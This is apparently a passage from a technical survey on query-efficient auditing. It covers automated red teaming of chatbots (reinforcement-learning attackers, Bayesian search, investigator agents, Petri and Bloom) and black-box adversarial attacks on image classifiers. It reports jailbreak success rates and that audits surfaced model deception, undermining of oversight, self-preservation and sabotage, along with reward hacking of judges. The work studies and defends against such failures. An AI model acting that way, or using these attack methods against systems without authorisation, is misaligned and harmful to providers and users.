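In early red teaming, people wrote the attacks by hand. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) came with a dataset of 38,961 such attacks. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated this step in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Their red-team model wrote questions, the target model answered them, and a classifier estimated the probability that each answer was offensive.

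Automated red teaming uses XDream's loop with two parts replaced. A language model replaces the image generator and keeps the search among fluent sentences, and a classifier's score replaces the firing rate. XDream kept its generator fixed and searched over its input codes, whereas red-teaming methods usually either select from texts the language model has already written or retrain it to write different ones. Searches that follow a gradient often produce gibberish, but Perez and colleagues wanted fluent questions that users might type.

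The target was a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. The red-team model first wrote a fixed list of 500,000 questions without any information about the target's answers. These questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%. The researchers then used those results in several ways, such as giving the red-team model successful questions as examples or training it further on them. The most effective method was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights so that it more often produces outputs that earn a high reward. Here the reward was based on how offensive the target's reply was judged to be. This raised the success rate above 40%, but it started from a model already trained on the successes among the first 500,000 questions. An auditor limited to 3,000 queries would not have such a model to start from.

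### Bayesian optimisation over a pool of prompts

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, tackled the query cost directly. They began with a large pool of candidate prompts, up to a million, which came from a language model or from existing dialogue datasets, and they looked for the ones worth sending. They valued a candidate $u$ as

$$L(u) = f(u) - \lambda\, g(u).$$

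Here $f(u)$ is the judge's score for the target's answer, between −1 and 1, and any score above zero counts as a failure. The diversity term $g(u)$ measures how many word sequences the candidate shares with prompts that have already produced failures, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that overlap counts. Only $f(u)$ costs a query. The method estimates it as follows:

1. It sends some prompts from the pool at random and records the scores.
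2. It fits a Gaussian process, the kind of surrogate that MindPilot uses for brain recordings. A separate language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together. For every untried prompt, the Gaussian process then gives a predicted score and a standard deviation, which is larger the further the prompt lies from those already tried.
3. It calculates an acquisition function, a number that expresses how useful each untried prompt would be as the next query.
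4. It sends a batch of prompts that rank highly and differ from one another, adds the new scores and refits the surrogate.

The acquisition function is the expected improvement,

$$\mathrm{EI}(u) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(L(u) - L^{+},\, 0)\big],$$

where $L^{+}$ is normally the best value found so far. Lee and colleagues made one change, treating every score above zero as zero when they calculate $L^{+}$. The search then gets no extra pressure to beat its worst failure, which suits an auditor who wants many failures.

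Suppose the search has already found a failure and the score has no diversity term, so that $L^{+} = 0$. The surrogate predicts a score of −0.1 for prompt A, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and −0.3 for prompt B, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Prompt A looks closer to a failure, but its expected improvement is only 0.008, against 0.12 for prompt B. The search tries B first because its predicted score is so uncertain that a high score is still quite possible.

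Lee and colleagues tested the method on BlenderBot-3B, an early open chatbot, with 20,000 queries per run. The table gives the percentage of queries that drew an offensive answer. The third column of results is for a method that learns nothing from the target. That method uses a classifier to rate how offensive each prompt is and sends the most offensive ones.

| Source of the prompts | Random | Bayesian | Most offensive prompts | Bayesian, with offensiveness ratings | Same, with word edits |
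|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom (language model) | 0.8 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 12.4 | 41.2 |
| OPT-66B (language model) | 4.2 | 11.4 | 41.5 | 52.5 | 72.3 |
| ConvAI2 (dialogues) | 1.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 45.0 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 40.2 |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 25.2 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 57.5 | 66.4 |

Learning from earlier answers helped most where failures were rarest. It multiplied the success rate by 13 on the Bloom prompts but only doubled it on the Bot Adversarial Dialogue prompts, which people had written to provoke chatbots. On the OPT-66B prompts, however, simply sending the most offensive ones worked almost four times as well as the basic Bayesian search. An auditor should therefore use any easily obtained clue about which prompts are likely to bring out a failure before sending queries to learn the same thing.

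The search improved most when it could change words in the prompts, which let it try prompts outside the original pool. It used one Gaussian process to estimate how high a score each prompt could reach after editing, and another to choose among the edited prompts. The search with editing also found failures that offensive wording alone could not explain. After the researchers removed every prompt that the classifier rated as offensive from the Bloom pool, this search still succeeded in 15.6% of queries, compared with 0.6% for random choice.

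Many auditors can't make 20,000 queries. With 5,000 queries to each of two chatbots built on GPT-3.5, the basic search raised the success rate from 35.5% to 76.3% on one and from 10.7% to 40.4% on the other. All these targets were easily made to fail by today's standards. On a harder target, the first few hundred answers might all receive the same safe score, which would give the surrogate little to learn from.

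### Investigators that infer the prompt from the answer

A Bayesian search starts over for every target and every kind of failure. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) instead trained an investigator, a language model that takes a description of an unwanted answer and writes prompts likely to produce it. Training takes a lot of compute, but the same investigator can handle many unwanted answers, which spreads that compute across them.

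They framed the task as posterior inference. Imagine sending the target an enormous random sample of ordinary prompts and keeping only those that drew a particular answer $y$. By Bayes' rule, the prompts that remain follow the distribution

$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(y \mid x)\, p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is how common prompt $x$ is in ordinary text and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the target gives answer $y$ to it. For a rare answer, the sample would have to be impossibly large. The investigator $q$ learns to approximate the same distribution by maximising

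$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[\log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x) - \log q(x \mid y)\big].$$

The first term rewards success. The second rewards fluency, since gibberish has a very low $p(x)$, and the last rewards variety by penalising prompts that the investigator already writes often. The expression equals $\log p(y)$ minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $q(x \mid y)$ and $p(x \mid y)$. That divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the best possible investigator writes prompts in the same proportions as the thought experiment. In practice, Li and colleagues gave the terms different weights.

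The researchers trained the investigator in stages. They collected the target's answers to a large set of prompts and taught the investigator to predict the prompt from the answer. Its prompts were usually on the right subject but did not reliably produce the answer. It then wrote several prompts for each answer, and further training favoured those that made the answer more probable. The investigator tended to rely on one trick, asking the target to repeat the answer. In later rounds, the researchers penalised prompts that earlier versions would have written, and new strategies appeared.

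Some behaviours, such as endorsing a common misconception, are defined by a description rather than an exact text. For these, one model wrote answers that fitted the description and another looked for prompts that would produce those answers. With 25 attempts per item, the full method got Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to endorse 85% of the listed misconceptions. A version aimed at harmful requests succeeded on all 50 requests in a standard test set, although the test's automatic grader sometimes gives false positives.

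An outside auditor can't train an investigator in this way on most commercial models, because the reward depends on $p(y \mid x)$ for a text $y$ that the researchers choose, and few commercial interfaces provide that probability. The auditor can instead train on an open model as a surrogate and try the resulting prompts on the real target. Prompts developed on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 98% of the same 50 requests against a larger Llama model, but on only 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and at most 28% against GPT-4o.

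Even those lower figures may depend a good deal on attacks written by people. The investigator's first training stage used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots that may include such attacks. When Li and colleagues replaced WildChat with synthetic conversations, the success rate fell to zero on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to at most 8% on GPT-4o.

### Rare failures and the propensity bound

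Reinforcement learning has trouble with rare behaviour. If a prompt produces the behaviour once in 10,000 answers, a handful of attempts will almost certainly earn no reward, the same result as for a prompt that never produces it. The reward then gives the investigator no basis for choosing between the two prompts. In 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, introduced the propensity bound to address this problem. According to a Transluce talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, the method samples from a separate proposal model to obtain a smoother reward.

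The quantity of interest is the target's propensity, which combines how often and how strongly its answers meet a criterion stated in ordinary language. The propensity bound is a number that the true propensity cannot fall below, as Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page explains. Mathematicians have a standard way to construct such a bound. Let $s(y)$ be the judge's score for an answer, between 0 and 1. The propensity on prompt $x$ is then the average score $S(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, s(y)$. If the proposal model $q$ writes answers that meet the criterion, Jensen's inequality gives

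$$\log S(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\log s(y) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)\big].$$

In the simplest case, the proposal model always writes the same dangerous answer $y$, which the judge scores 1. The inequality then reduces to $S(x) \ge p(y \mid x)$, so the target must fail at least as often as it gives that one answer. Suppose the target gives this answer with probability one in a billion after a first wording of the question and one in ten million after a second. Neither wording would produce the failure in a few thousand attempts, but the bound is 100 times higher for the second, and the investigator can learn from the difference.

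A failure can be common even when the bound is low, because the target might phrase the dangerous answer in thousands of ways that the proposal model never writes. The bound rises as the proposal model gets better at imitating those phrasings. A high bound shows that the failure is common on the prompts tested, but these may be unlike the questions that customers ask, though Transluce trained its investigators to write realistic prompts. Calculating the bound also requires the probability that the target assigns to a chosen text. Transluce worked with open-weight models, which anyone can download, including versions of Llama and Qwen.

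*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue that Transluce published a year later, lists more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models, each of which a single ordinary-looking prompt can trigger. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, answered in Russian when asked in English about an overcrowded lifeboat. Other models encouraged self-harm. One of the two search methods used access to the model's internals to evolve prompts towards a behaviour. The other needed only black-box access, and generated and tested a great many prompts. After finding a pattern, the researchers sampled many more answers to estimate how often it occurred, and the rates ranged from about 1% to nearly 100%.

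### Adaptive search against fixed test sets

Huang and colleagues compared adaptive search with the fixed tests that most evaluations use. They looked for three failures: withdrawing a correct answer when the user objects, ignoring a preference the user stated earlier (such as a dietary restriction), and producing harmful text. They tested five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

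The researchers sorted search methods by their contact with the target. Static methods, such as published test sets and prompts from a language model given only the goal, have no contact with it. Offline methods learn from existing conversations with the target, here 140,000, but get no feedback on the tests they write. Online methods send each new test to the target and learn from the result. Their own online method, EMBER, trains a small language model by reinforcement learning. The model writes several messages for the same conversation, the target replies, and training favours the messages that score above their group's average. If every message in a group fails, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing, a problem the propensity bound addresses.

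With a few thousand queries, the online methods succeeded in 45% of attempts to elicit withdrawn answers, 19% for ignored preferences and 77% for harmful text. These averages use the better of two versions of EMBER for each target, one that writes a single message and one that writes two in sequence. The offline method succeeded in 10% of attempts for withdrawn answers and 13% for harmful text, and never got a target to ignore a preference.

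The published tests for withdrawn answers date from February 2024, and within a year new models passed nearly all of them. Of the five targets, three never failed these tests and one failed 1.4% of the time, but EMBER made the same four models fail in 21% to 52% of attempts. The newer models had learned to handle the published examples but still had the underlying weakness.

The results for ignored preferences favour adaptive search less than the averages suggest, and show that a good handwritten test can still beat a search. On the three smallest models, the published tests produced failures in 35% to 40% of cases, compared with 20% to 25% for EMBER. EMBER did better only on the two largest models, with 13% and 16% against 5% for the published tests. There were only 20 test conversations, so 5% is a single failure.

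EMBER trained on the same 73 opening questions that the researchers used to measure its success at eliciting withdrawn answers. This is reasonable for an auditor who wants to find failures on those questions, but it does not show how well the method would do on others. In a separate test on one target, EMBER trained on a single opening question and reached an average success rate of 30% across the whole set, so the weakness it found was not specific to that question.

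Attacks with more messages were not reliably better. On harmful text, the two-message version did much worse than the single-message version against four of the five targets, and against one of them success fell from 96% to 30%. Huang and colleagues suggest that when several messages lead up to a failure, it is harder during training to determine which of them helped.

### Auditing agents: Petri and Bloom

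Training a useful investigator takes thousands of queries. An auditing agent avoids this by relying on what a capable language model has already learned about how people probe chatbots. The agent's weights stay fixed, and it adapts its queries based on the conversation so far.

The best-known example is Petri, which Anthropic released as an open-source tool in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction, such as a suspicion about the target model or a situation to put it in. According to Anthropic, an auditor model then converses with the target over many turns and simulates the users and tools the scenario requires. An unofficial summary, also titled *Petri*, adds that the auditor can rewrite the target's standing instructions, invent new tools, and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another direction. Afterwards, a judge model scores the transcript for signs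 of misconduct.

Rolling back is useful to an auditor with a small query budget. Suppose the retailer's chatbot recommends a strong acid in its fifth reply. The auditor can return to that point and try different follow-up questions without repeating the first five turns. This only works if the interface accepts an edited conversation history, which the chat window on a shop's website normally does not. Long conversations also use up the budget quickly, since 3,000 queries allow only 100 conversations of 30 turns.

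In its first trial, on 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions, Petri brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with human misuse, according to Anthropic's *Petri* announcement. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make the tests look more realistic, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the findings come from simulated situations. The seed instructions also largely determine which failures Petri can find, so the auditor is unlikely to ask about household chemicals, for example, if no seed mentions them.

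Bloom, which Anthropic announced on its *Alignment Science Blog* in December 2025, measures one behaviour at a time by generating many scenarios. Anthropic used it to compare 16 models on four behaviours, including self-preservation and instructed sabotage, and developed all four tests in only a few days. Anthropic reports an elicitation rate, the share of conversations in which the judge scores the behaviour at 7 out of 10 or higher. Because this rate is measured on Bloom's own scenarios, it can be used to rank models but not to estimate how often the retailer's customers would encounter the behaviour.

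Agents can also get stuck on their early hypotheses. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an Anthropic agent that tended to do this when it looked for a hidden goal that researchers had planted in a model. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts. As with XDream, several runs found things that a single run missed, and pooling the findings of many agents run in parallel raised the success rate to 42%.

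### Why a search finds the same failure again and again

When Perez and colleagues pushed reinforcement learning hardest, 78% of the resulting questions contained the word "invisible". Most were versions of one question about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. EMBER likewise settled on one pattern for each kind of failure. The pattern for withdrawn answers was an indignant objection to whatever the target had just told the user.

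The objective itself encourages this. Suppose prompt A succeeds 96% of the time and prompt B 95%. A model that maximises its average success should write prompt A every time, since any use of B lowers the average. It gains nothing from the fact that B might reveal a different fault. Rewarding variety changes the answer. If $s(x)$ is the success rate of prompt $x$ and the model maximises average success plus $\beta$ times the entropy of its prompts (a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices), the best distribution is

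$$q(x) \propto e^{s(x)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and only those two prompts to choose from, the model would write A 52% of the time and B 48%. A third prompt that succeeds 20% of the time would hardly ever appear. A larger $\beta$ would make the model write it more often, but more queries would fail.

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues measured this trade-off at OpenAI in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They had a language model produce a long list of different goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for the judge, and then trained an attacker to pursue those goals against GPT-4 Turbo. In the multi-step version, the attacker made a series of attempts at each goal and got a higher reward for attempts that differed from its earlier ones. The researchers multiplied the rewards for success, variety and brevity together,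 so a high score on one could not make up for a very low score on another.

| Method | Success rate | Diversity of attacks | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example, no training | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning for success alone | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity reward | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, multi-step | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
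| Separate goals, multi-step, reward for new style | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Training for success alone produced nearly identical attacks, while prompting without training produced varied attacks that almost never worked. The curiosity reward from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) penalises attacks that resemble earlier ones. Its results varied greatly between training runs, and the attacks looked fairly uniform to human readers despite their higher diversity score.

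A diversity score can mislead in the same way as a success score. Lee and colleagues' measure is based on shared word sequences, so a reworded version of the same trick counts as new. Beutel and colleagues found that their attacker could raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text, so they introduced the reward for brevity. For the last row of the table, they removed the part of each attack's numerical representation that reflected its goal and compared the rest, which mostly reflected style. Diversity rewards can also make training unstable. When Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) added one in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, some runs improved and others collapsed.

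A quality-diversity archive deals with the problem by storing the best prompt of each kind separately. The auditor sets up a grid of, for example, ten product types by ten kinds of customer, and keeps the highest-scoring prompt found so far in each of the 100 cells. The search changes a prompt from one cell, often to fit another, and the new version replaces the prompt in its cell only if it scores higher. A strong prompt about drains can never replace a weaker one about paint stripper, because they are in different cells. Rainbow Teaming (2024) is the best-known red-teaming method of this kind. Beutel and colleagues note that it achieves diverse attacks but needs more curation, since somebody has to choose the categories. If failures differ only in ways the categories don't cover, they fall in the same cell and the archive keeps just one. The grid also divides the query budget, so 3,000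 queries over 100 cells leave 30 for each.

### When the judge is wrong

All these methods depend on an automatic judge, and such judges misclassify some replies. In one example from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming*, the classifier assigned a 98.7% probability of toxicity to the target's polite explanation that cats cannot be friends with humans.

When real failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them even if the judge has a small error rate. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers and the retailer's chatbot gives dangerous advice on 1 in 10,000 questions. Among 3,000 random questions, the auditor can expect about 30 false alarms and 0.3 real failures. An adaptive search makes this worse because it favors questions similar to those already flagged. If the judge flags every answer that mentions acid, the search will soon ask mostly about acid.

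Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without achieving the intended goal. In *WeirdChat*, the first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as a harmful recommendation. Chowdhury and colleagues found that automated searches often exploited such mistakes, especially when the real behaviour was hard to produce. Padmakumar and colleagues saw more reward hacking when they trained an attacker on a single automatic detector than when they used many goals, each with its own grading instructions.

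An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how success is judged. The rates in Beutel and colleagues' table come from a general moderation tool, which checks whether the target's answer is unsafe in any way. When the researchers instead checked whether the answer met the attack's specific goal, the success rate fell from 0.89 to 0.15 for separate goals and from 0.86 to 0.03 for the multi-step versions. The attackers had mostly learned to elicit answers that the moderation tool would flag, regardless of the goal they were given.

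The most direct check is for a person to read the flagged answers. This is enough to show that a failure exists, and clearing 30 false alarms takes perhaps an hour. For larger numbers, the auditor can use a second judge that played no part in the search, as *NeuroVolve* did with its second model of the brain. Padmakumar and colleagues trained their attacker with a language model as judge, then tested it on new goals with separate detectors, mostly fixed rules that look for particular patterns in the text. The success rate was 85% on the training goals, as judged by a language model, and 29% on the new goals, as judged by the detectors. The new goals were also unfamiliar to the attacker, so the change of judge explains only part of the drop. The detectors can also miss a failure that takes an unexpected form.

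Chowdhury and colleagues improved the judge. A person labelled answers that the search had found, and wherever the judge disagreed with the label, a language model revised the judge's instructions. They repeated this until the judge and the person agreed consistently. Because the labelled answers came from the search, the revisions targeted the mistakes that the search was exploiting.

None of this catches failures that the judge overlooks. If the judge gives a dangerous answer a low score, that score doesn't steer the search toward similar prompts, and a person who reads only flagged answers won't see it. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold for flagging an answer and accepting more false alarms. An auditor can also read a random sample of the answers that the judge passed. If three out of 100 are dangerous, the judge is missing failures that the search should have followed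 up.

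## Query-efficient attacks on classifiers

An image classifier answers with a label from a fixed list, so an auditor who knows what a picture shows can tell whether the label is wrong without a judge. This makes it easier to measure how many queries a search needs. Researchers usually look for adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of a network that recognises a tiger cat but labels the same picture a bus after small changes to its pixels.

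To a classifier $C$, a colour picture $x$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, three for each pixel. If $C$ labels $x$ correctly, an adversarial example is a picture $x'$ with

$$C(x') \neq C(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon.$$

Researchers measure the distance $\|x' - x\|$ in two main ways. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single number, so a limit of 0.05 lets each number move by 5% of its range. The $\ell_2$ distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit on either distance is meant to ensure that the picture still shows the same thing, so its correct label doesn't change. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, such as "dog" for a picture of skiers, and needs more queries.

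### Estimating a gradient from scores

A score-based attack uses the classifier's score for each label, while a label-only attack sees just the winning label. With scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient that the weights would have revealed. Let $f(x)$ be the score of the label the attacker wants. The finite-difference method changes one number at a time by a small amount $h$:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x)}{h},$$

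where $e_i$ is a list with 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. This takes one query for each number in the picture, plus one for $f(x)$. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, calculated the cost for a network that takes larger pictures, using a more accurate version that needs two queries per number. One gradient would take 536,406 queries, and an attack can require hundreds of gradients. They therefore updated only a few numbers at a time.

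The alternative is to change all the numbers at once in a random direction $u$, whose entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. If $g$ is the true gradient and $\sigma$ is small, then

$$f(x + \sigma u) \approx f(x) + \sigma\, (g \cdot u).$$

Multiplying by $u/\sigma$ and averaging over all possible directions gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f(x + \sigma u)\, u}{\sigma}\right] \approx \frac{f(x)}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}[u] + \mathbb{E}[u u^{\top}]\, g = g,$$

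because the average of $u$ is zero and the average of $u u^{\top}$ is the identity matrix. ALOPEX relies on much the same correlation between random changes and responses, and the method belongs to the same family as CMA-ES. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, reduce the noise by testing each direction together with its opposite, which cancels the $f(x)$ term.

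Take a picture with only two numbers, a score of 0.30 and a true gradient of $(2, -1)$, which the attacker does not know. With $\sigma = 0.01$, two random directions might give these results:

| Direction $u$ | Score at $x + \sigma u$ | Score at $x - \sigma u$ | Slope along $u$ | Slope times $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 0.4) | 0.318 | 0.282 | 1.8 | (1.98, 0.72) |
| (−0.5, 1.3) | 0.277 | 0.323 | −2.3 | (1.15, −2.99) |

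The slope is the difference between the two scores divided by $2\sigma$. Averaging the last column gives an estimate of about $(1.57, -1.14)$, which points within 10 degrees of the true gradient. The attacker would raise the first number and lower the second.

In two dimensions this saves no queries, since finite differences would have given the exact answer with the same four or fewer. It helps with large pictures, where the attacker can take a step long before the estimate is accurate. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per step on pictures with 268,203 numbers. An estimate from 25 random directions and their opposites is then typically more than 89 degrees away from the true gradient. A step in that direction still raises the score on average, however, and the attacker can take more than 10,000 such steps with the queries that the method in *ZOO* needs for one full gradient.

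After each step, the attack cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on Inception v3, a standard image-recognition network, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05. The last column of the table shows the cost at $2.40 per 1,000 queries, roughly what the image-recognition company Clarifai charged at the time.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Cost per picture |
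|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

When the classifier returned only labels, the attack had to compute its own score. It added random noise to a picture 50 times and counted how often the classifier still gave the desired label, so each score took 50 queries.

### Square Attack

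An attacker with scores can also do without gradients. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use random search, which makes a random change and keeps it only if it helps. The $\ell_\infty$ version works as follows:

1. It covers the picture with vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, that shift the colours up or down by the full amount allowed.
2. It picks a square at a random position. For each of the three colours, it shifts the whole square up or down by the full amount.
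3. It queries the classifier. If the correct label's lead over the runner-up has shrunk, it keeps the new square, and otherwise it discards it.
4. It repeats the last two steps with squares that get smaller on a fixed schedule, until the label changes or the budget runs out.

With the same limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per picture, the attack failed on 0.3% of pictures for Inception v3 and on almost none for two other networks. Successful attacks took an average of 197 queries for Inception v3, and 73 and 31 for the other two. On one network the median was one query, because the stripes alone were usually enough. These attacks were untargeted, which is easier, and that partly explains the gap between 197 queries and the 11,550 of Ilyas and colleagues.

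The shape of the changes accounts for much of the attack's efficiency. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the changed pixels at random instead of grouping them into squares, the average number of queries needed on one network rose from 73 to 339. These networks apply filters to small square patches of a picture, so changing a whole square can affect a filter more strongly. An auditor can know that a type of model works this way without access to the particular model's weights.

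### Following the boundary with labels alone

Labels give no sign of progress until the answer changes. Brendel and colleagues got round this by starting from a picture that already has a wrong label, however different it looks, and moving it towards the original. Their Boundary Attack repeats a short cycle:

1. It takes a small random step sideways, which leaves the distance to the original unchanged, and checks that the label is still wrong.
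2. If so, it takes a small step towards the original and checks again. It keeps the new picture only if the label is still wrong.
3. It adjusts the step sizes. When about half the sideways steps keep the wrong label, the boundary between right and wrong labels is nearly flat at that scale. If far fewer do, the steps are too long.

The final pictures were about as close to the originals as those from leading attacks with full access to the network. But on ResNet-50, a standard network, the attack made 1.2 million queries per picture before it stopped improving, although far fewer were enough to make the changes hard to see.

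The Boundary Attack makes little use of rejected steps, whereas *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses them to choose its next direction. It first finds a point on the boundary by repeatedly halving the gap between a wrongly labelled picture and the original. It then tries many small random changes to that point, multiplies each change by +1 if the resulting label is wrong and −1 if it is right, and averages the results. This average estimates the direction that leads most directly into the region of wrong labels. The attack takes a step in that direction, returns to the boundary at a point closer to the original, and repeats.

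The table shows the median $\ell_2$ distance from the original on ResNet-50 for both methods.

| Queries per picture | Boundary Attack, any wrong label | HopSkipJumpAttack, any wrong label | Boundary Attack, chosen label | HopSkipJumpAttack, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 87.49 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 82.91 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 40.92 | 10.95 |

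On the usual colour scale of 0 to 255, a distance of 2.30 means a typical change of about 1.5 per colour value, which is practically invisible. A distance of 71.99 means a change of about 47, which anyone would notice. An auditor with 3,000 queries could therefore expect to find a subtle change that causes an error on a typical picture, but probably not one that causes a specific error chosen in advance, and the search would use all 3,000 queries on that one picture.

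### Query counts and defences in 2025 and 2026

Recent work concentrates on label-only attacks, since many commercial services return no scores. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes the usual workflow as finding a point on the decision boundary and then reducing the change to the original input. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the reduction with momentum from earlier steps and, optionally, gradients from surrogate models. This method used queries more efficiently than 13 earlier attacks. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) searches the input codes of an image generator, as XDream does.

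For targeted attacks, finding a good starting direction can take much of the query budget. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) limits the search to directions that move every pixel value up or down by the same amount. It chooses whether each value goes up or down by comparing the original picture with a photograph that already has the desired label. On ImageNet, such a direction led to the desired label 10.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% when the photograph showed something else. The attack generates many variations of these directions and screens each with a single query. It had a higher success rate than five rivals at every budget tested, from 500 to 5,000 queries per picture. Targeted label-only attacks are now being compared at budgets hundreds of times smaller than the 2.7 million queries of 2018, though outperforming rivals does not necessarily mean that an attack has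 a high success rate.

The ranking was the same for networks given adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples to the training data. This training makes errors harder to find but does not eliminate them.

Another defence, stateful detection, looks for attacks in a customer's query history. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that label-only attacks need many highly similar queries, often up to tens of thousands. A provider that compares new queries with earlier ones can notice this pattern and block the account. An auditor using these methods produces the same pattern, so they may need the provider's agreement beforehand.

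### What a successful or failed attack proves

Let $d(x)$ be the distance from a picture $x$ to the nearest picture that the classifier gets wrong. An attack that succeeds at distance $r$ proves that $d(x) \le r$. A failed attack gives no lower bound on $d(x)$, because it may not have tried a misclassified picture very close to $x$.

Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits, with an $\ell_2$ limit of 2.5. The table gives the classifier's robust accuracy, the share of pictures it still labelled correctly after each attack.

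| Attack | Access | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SignHunter | Scores, 10,000 queries | 94.9% |
| SimBA | Scores, 10,000 queries | 75.8% |
| Gradient attack, 100 restarts | Full | 36.0% |
| Bandits | Scores, 10,000 queries | 32.4% |
| Square Attack | Scores, 10,000 queries | 2.4% |

An auditor who used only SignHunter might have called this classifier robust. SignHunter tests only changes that alter every number in the input by the same amount. These are a small part of the changes the limit allows, and most of the errors were outside this search space. The true robust accuracy is at most 2.4%, and a better attack could lower that bound again.

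The gradient attack did worse than Square Attack despite its full access because of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are little help in finding nearby errors. Developers have mistaken this for robustness. Defensive distillation cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%, but Brendel and colleagues used labels alone to find adversarial examples against it, and these were not much farther from the original inputs than those for an undefended network. An auditor should therefore run several attacks that work on different principles and report the lowest robust accuracy measured as an upper bound on the true value.

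### Randomised smoothing: a certificate from queries

Queries can yield a lower bound, but for a modified classifier. Randomised smoothing takes an existing classifier $C$ and builds a new one, $G$, which returns the label that $C$ gives most often when random noise is added to the picture:

$$G(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(C(x + \nu) = c\big), \qquad \nu \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

If $C$ gives the top label to noisy copies with probability at least $p > 1/2$, then $G$ gives the same label to every picture within an $\ell_2$ distance of

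$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved this without any assumptions about how $C$ works. The proof relies on the fact that a small change $\delta$ to the picture only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, the probability of the top label falls to

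$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < R$. The top label therefore remains the most common one.

The auditor has to estimate $p$ from a sample. In the best case, all $n$ noisy copies get the same label, and the auditor can say with 99.9% confidence that $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/n}$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, this gives:

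| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on $p$ | Certified distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 3,000 | 0.9977 | 0.71 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

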